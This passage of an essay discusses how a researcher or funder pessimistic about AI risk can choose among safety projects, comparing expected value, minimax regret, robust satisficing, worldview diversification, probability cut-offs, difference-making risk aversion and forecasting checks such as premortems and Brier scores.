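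The last row should worry a pessimist most, because people who believe in the hard world rarely have a reason to put its chance of survival at 2% rather than 1%. Forethought suggests that someone radically uncertain about a probability should spread their belief fairly evenly over orders of magnitude in the odds. On that advice, the researcher should try values such as 0.2% and 10%, not just 1% and 3%. At 0.2%, the broad project is about five times as good as the specialised one.

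A possible reversal isn't a reason to switch, though. If effects of 0.5 and 0.3 are equally likely, the specialised project's average gain is 0.77 points, which is still more than 0.66. The researcher should change projects only if they think the higher figure has less than about a one in four chance of being right. The test shows what to investigate. Here, an experiment on the specialised technique would be more useful than another month spent refining p(doom).

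### Regret and robust methods

Some analysts prefer not to use probabilities when the evidence for them is so poor, a situation they call deep uncertainty. One old rule for such cases is to minimise maximum regret. A project's regret in a given world is how much less it gains than the best project for that world. The broad project's largest regret is 1.05 points, in the hard world, and the specialised project's is 2.50, in the easier one. Each has zero regret in the other world. The researcher therefore chooses the broad project.

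The researcher would have made the same choice even with 99% credence in the hard world, which is difficult to defend. The rule's result also depends on how one measures regret. Analysts sometimes express regret as a share of the best achievable result. In the hard world, choosing the broad project would leave humanity's chance of survival 32% lower than it could have been. In the easier world, choosing the specialised project would leave it only 5% lower, so under this measure the rule favours the specialised project.

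Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine a more elaborate method called Robust Decision Making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed. They describe how Robalino and Lempert used it in 2000 to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two:

1. Build a computer model of how people and firms would respond to each policy.
2. Find a plausible range for each uncertain quantity in the model, and generate many possible futures from those ranges. The study used 1,611.
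3. Pick out the few quantities that matter most to the choice, and calculate each policy's regret as they vary.
4. Look for a policy with low regret in most futures, and identify the conditions in which it does badly.
5. Search the remaining possibilities for counterexamples, then improve the policies and repeat.

The combined policy could work better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology had increasing returns or people could learn about it by adopting it. This is more useful to a minister than a ranking alone, because it shows which facts the choice depends on.

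Supporters of the method usually recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that performs acceptably across the widest range of possibilities. Suppose the researcher would accept any gain of at least 0.5 points and thinks the right credence in the easier world could be anything from 5% to 50%. The specialised project is acceptable throughout that range, while the broad one is acceptable only above 13%. But if the minimum acceptable gain is 1.1 points, the broad project is acceptable over more of the range than the specialised one. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how to set the minimum.

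One argument for asking which options are acceptable, rather than which is best, is that similar options can split support. Suppose 60% of the possibilities favour a combined climate policy and 40% favour a tax. If the combined policy is then offered in two versions, they may split the 60% between them, leaving the tax with the largest share. Counting every option that is acceptable under each possibility avoids this.

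A more serious worry is that robust satisficing may implicitly reintroduce probabilities. To say that a project does well across "more" of the range, the researcher must decide how much weight to give each part, and weighting every part equally looks a lot like giving every part the same probability. There is also little evidence that the method leads to better long-term decisions, since analysts began using it only around the turn of the century and it is too early to see the long-term results.

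Many AI policy proposals have a similar aim but don't use the modelling. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep its options open. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers adjust quickly as conditions change, set risk thresholds suited to complex systems, and have the resources to act early and scale up. Policies like these would help in many futures. But Frelinger and Mueller's strategy doesn't try to slow AI down, so someone who thinks humanity can't survive without a halt would see it as robust only across the futures that were already fairly safe.

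### Dividing money among worldviews

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, divides its money among several worldviews, or views of how to do good. *Worldview Diversification* names four that guide its grants. They emphasise measurable gains in human wellbeing, the prevention of global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. Coefficient Giving sets each worldview's share without a precise formula, based largely on how credible it finds the worldview overall.

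It mainly argues that these worldviews disagree about values, and that there may be no common scale for comparing a year of human life with the suffering of farmed animals. It accepts that dividing the money won't achieve the most by any single standard. It also rejects the popular argument that philanthropists should diversify as investors do, because investors diversify to avoid ruin, whereas a philanthropist can't go bankrupt in the same sense and can take more risk.

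The hard and easier worlds differ in their facts, and the researcher wants humanity to survive in both, so the argument from values doesn't apply here. If the researcher split their effort equally between the two projects, the expected gain would be about 0.80 points, less than if they put all their effort into the specialised project.

Coefficient Giving's practical argument applies better. The best opportunities in any area run out, so a large funder gets less from each extra dollar. If the first half of the money achieves 80% of what the whole sum would for either project, splitting the money would add about 1.35 points, compared with 1.00 from funding the specialised project alone. A person with one career seldom faces such steep diminishing returns, and Coefficient Giving thinks smaller donors can sensibly focus on a single area.

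### Ignoring very small chances

A researcher's chance of averting a catastrophe may be one in 20,000 or less, and some philosophers think people should disregard chances that small. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton argues for treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* describes the usual procedure as setting the probability of very unlikely outcomes to zero and then maximising expected value over the rest.

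Expected value can recommend absurd gambles. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Every swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by only a thousandth, so each one raises the expected value. After 50,000 swaps the prize is immense, but the chance of getting it is below one in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

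Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of choice under uncertainty has at least one of three uncomfortable implications. It sometimes requires giving up a sure benefit for a minuscule chance of a vast one, sometimes requires refusing an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

The paradox matters less for choosing among AI projects than for comparing AI safety with, say, malaria nets. If two projects both aim at humanity's survival, the enormous value of survival is the same for both and cancels out, so the better project is the one that raises the chance of survival more.

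Any cut-off is also arbitrary. The forum post *Summary*, which outlines a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, gives two historical suggestions. The naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, the chance of a 56-year-old dying on a given day, which most people ignore. Condorcet, reasoning similarly, proposed one in 144,768. A researcher who would avert 16 microdooms has about a one in 62,500 chance of preventing catastrophe, which they should ignore under Buffon's cut-off but not under Condorcet's.

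Kosonen's main objection concerns groups. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and 100,000 people can each launch a cheap rocket that has one chance in 20,000 of deflecting it. If they all launched, the chance of success would be over 99%, but under Buffon's rule each of them could dismiss their own chance, and everyone would die. Kosonen concludes that people should consider what the group can achieve. A commenter replied that someone who cares only about results has no reason to count the group's chances when they control only their own rocket. The commenter may be right, but someone who maximises expected value would launch anyway, because one chance in 20,000 of saving everyone is easily worth the price of a cheap rocket.

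Strict cut-offs can also be expensive when they are set at higher probabilities. Tulloch and colleagues found that if New Zealand refused every project with less than a 75% chance of success, it would have to spend NZ$60 million a year to manage 270 species. It could manage about as many for half the money by giving risky projects a lower score instead of refusing them.

### Wanting to have made a difference

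People who refuse long odds may worry less about the probabilities than about spending their lives on something that achieves nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that wanting to make a difference oneself can conflict with wanting the world to go well.

The conflict is obvious in the simplest case. Jacinta and Abdullah both see a drowning child, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would be the better rescuer, but Jacinta wants to be the one who saves the child, so she jumps in before he can.

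Their main target, which they call difference-making risk aversion, is harder to spot. It is a dislike of uncertainty about how much good one does oneself. In one example, a coin toss will decide how well the world goes. If nobody acts, the world's value will be 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Action A would add 10 either way, while Action B would add nothing on heads and 21 on tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
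|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 10 | 0 |
| Action A | 20 | 10 |
| Action B | 10 | 21 |

With A the world has an even chance of ending up at 20 or 10, and with B at 21 or 10. Anyone who cares only about the world should prefer B. Someone who is averse to making no difference may still choose A, because it is certain to do some good. If they value a contribution at the square root of its size, they will choose B only if it adds more than 40 on tails.

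When several people each try to avoid the risk of making no difference, they can together do less good than they could have. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors who can each take a safe option, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risks are linked so that if both donors take the risky option, exactly one will succeed, and together they will certainly save four lives. But each donor picks the safe option to avoid a 50% chance of saving nobody, so together they save four lives and do some needless harm. Two AI funders could make the same mistake if exactly one of two safety techniques will work and neither wants to risk funding the one that fails.

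Somebody with a high p(doom) is especially likely to favor projects that feel safe over those with higher expected value, because most projects that could affect survival will probably achieve nothing. Suppose a person could teach a course that adds 0.01 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, or do research that has a 2% chance of adding one percentage point. The research is worth twice as much in expectation, but the course feels safer because the students will certainly learn something. That feeling is partly mistaken, because if what matters is whether humanity survives, the research has a 1 in 5,000 chance of making the difference, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the course.

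Greaves and colleagues don't say the wish to make a difference is wrong. It may express a desire for a meaningful life, which people are entitled to want. They also note that someone who maximises expected impact avoids these traps, and that two donors who care only about what they achieve together would avoid the second. Someone who finds long odds demoralising may therefore benefit from thinking of their work as one of many research bets, at least one of which will probably succeed.

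### Checking the estimates

Maximising expected value holds up best of these rules, but only if people can keep their hopes from biasing their estimates. Several safeguards may help, though most of the evidence for them comes from tasks that take days or months.

Forecasts should come partly from people who aren't responsible for the plan. Buehler, Griffin and Ross found that students finished their theses late, and that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take but not how long other people's will. Outsiders know less about the project but have less reason to imagine it going smoothly.

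Forecasters should write down their predictions and score them. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a campaigner gives a law an 80% chance of passing and it fails, the campaigner scores 0.64, while a colleague who said 20% scores 0.04. In a long-running geopolitical forecasting tournament, less than an hour of training in probability improved people's scores by roughly 6 to 11%. The tournament's questions had clear answers within months, so a funder could use the method to predict whether a law will pass, but not whether it will prevent an AI catastrophe.

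In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. In a 2010 experiment by Klein and two colleagues, students who did a premortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than students who criticised it in other ways. The experiment didn't test whether lower confidence led to better plans. A pessimist needs to imagine the project itself failing, such as a minister ignoring its report, because imagining the end of the world will produce the same list for every project.

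The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a test that may suit pessimists better. A policy's supporters try to write a plausible, concrete story in which the policy makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals fail this test, and that seeing where a story fails helps people improve the proposal. It bases these claims on experience and hasn't measured how well the test works.

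Shrinking uncertain estimates towards a base rate (the average for similar projects) can also change the choice. Suppose earlier projects like the specialised one added about 0.2 to the log odds, and the researcher gives equal weight to that average and their own estimate of 0.5. The corrected effect is 0.35, and the expected gain drops from 1.00 points to 0.65, just below the broad project's 0.66. Britain's Treasury has officials adjust the estimated costs of public projects in a similar way, based on past overruns. AI safety has no such record, so the 0.2 would be a guess.

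Stopping rules protect people from their own loyalty to a plan. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students gave more money to a company division that had done badly if they had chosen to fund it themselves than if they believed someone else had. This is stronger evidence that such loyalty exists than that stopping rules counter it, but it suggests letting someone other than the founder decide whether a project has met its stopping rule.

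### One procedure for a person and for a funder

The parts that have survived these comparisons fit together as follows.

1. Write down a few different futures, including one in which the gloomy view is wrong, and give each a range of probabilities.
2. For each option, say which decision or technique it would change. Estimate the chance of survival in each future with it and without it, allowing for who else would do the work and for any harm.
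3. Do a premortem. Ask people with no stake in the project, some of them less pessimistic, to estimate the same steps, and shrink the least certain figures the most.
4. Calculate the expected gains, then vary each estimate across its range and note which ones change the ranking.
5. If one option stays ahead, choose it. If two are close, look for a cheap test that could separate them. If there isn't one, prefer the option that suits the person better, teaches them more or is easier to reverse.
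6. Before starting, record predictions about events that will happen within a year or two, and set a date and a condition for stopping. Whoever stops a project goes back to the list and picks the next best one.

If an option could do irreversible harm, outside reviewers should also be able to block it.

For the researcher in the two-world example, shrinking the specialised project's estimated effect leaves the two projects almost level. Aptitude should then count for more than another round of estimates, because being 10% better at one kind of work matters more than the 0.01-point difference between the projects. If the researcher is equally suited to both, they could agree with a colleague on what result would make them choose the broad project, then spend three months testing the specialised technique on a small model.

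A funder can do more, such as paying for the independent forecasts, supporting both projects if returns diminish, and recalculating the remaining options after each grant. It can also build the stopping rule into the grant. In the earlier example of a treaty campaign, the funder should back the campaign only while the chance that governments are open to a treaty is above 15%. Suppose that chance starts at 20%, and the probability that a minister commissions an official study within a year is 60% if governments are open and 10% if they aren't. If no study appears in that year, the chance falls to 10% and the funder should move the money elsewhere. If one does appear, the chance rises to 60% and the funder should give the campaign more money.

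In the example that introduced the two ways of choosing badly, a bold project had a 1% chance of adding 2 points and a modest one was worth 0.05 points in expectation. A paralysed researcher who works through these steps will see that the modest project is better than doing nothing. An optimist who gives the bold project a 20% chance will learn in step 3 that outsiders put it much lower, and in step 4 that the bold project is better only if its chance of working is above 2.5%.

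The procedure can still fail through optimism or despair. If all the outsiders share the optimist's enthusiasm and say 5%, the optimist will choose the bold project and lose 0.03 points. A despairing person may write zero beside every project, which would make none of them appear worth doing. The less pessimistic reviewers are meant to question those zeros, but somebody in deep despair may never ask for reviewers, and may need help from a friend or a doctor before a spreadsheet is useful. Nobody has tested the whole procedure against simpler ones.

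### The objection to invented numbers

Critics may object that all these figures are made up, and that writing "0.65 points" makes a guess look like a measurement. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't fix the probabilities, but still advises policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values" and maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad explain that this advice worries people because a policy that looks best on someone's best guess at the probabilities might be disastrous on others that the evidence allows just as well.

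People who decide without numbers still rely on guesses about probability. If the researcher's estimates of the gains are right, anyone who picks the specialised project and wants the best expected result is assuming that the chance of the easier world is below 30%. Writing that assumption down lets colleagues dispute it.

People should report their conclusions with the threshold included, as in "The specialised project is better unless the easier world is more than 30% likely." They can defend that claim without showing that the chance is exactly 20%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly gives likelihoods as ranges and states separately how confident it is in the evidence.

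Sometimes the ranges will be so wide that either project could be ten times better than the other. The critics are then right that the calculation can't rank them, and a funder who picks a winner from scores given to two decimal places is misleading people. The funder can still rule out projects that do badly across the whole range, and can spend a little on the remaining project that will show soonest whether it works.
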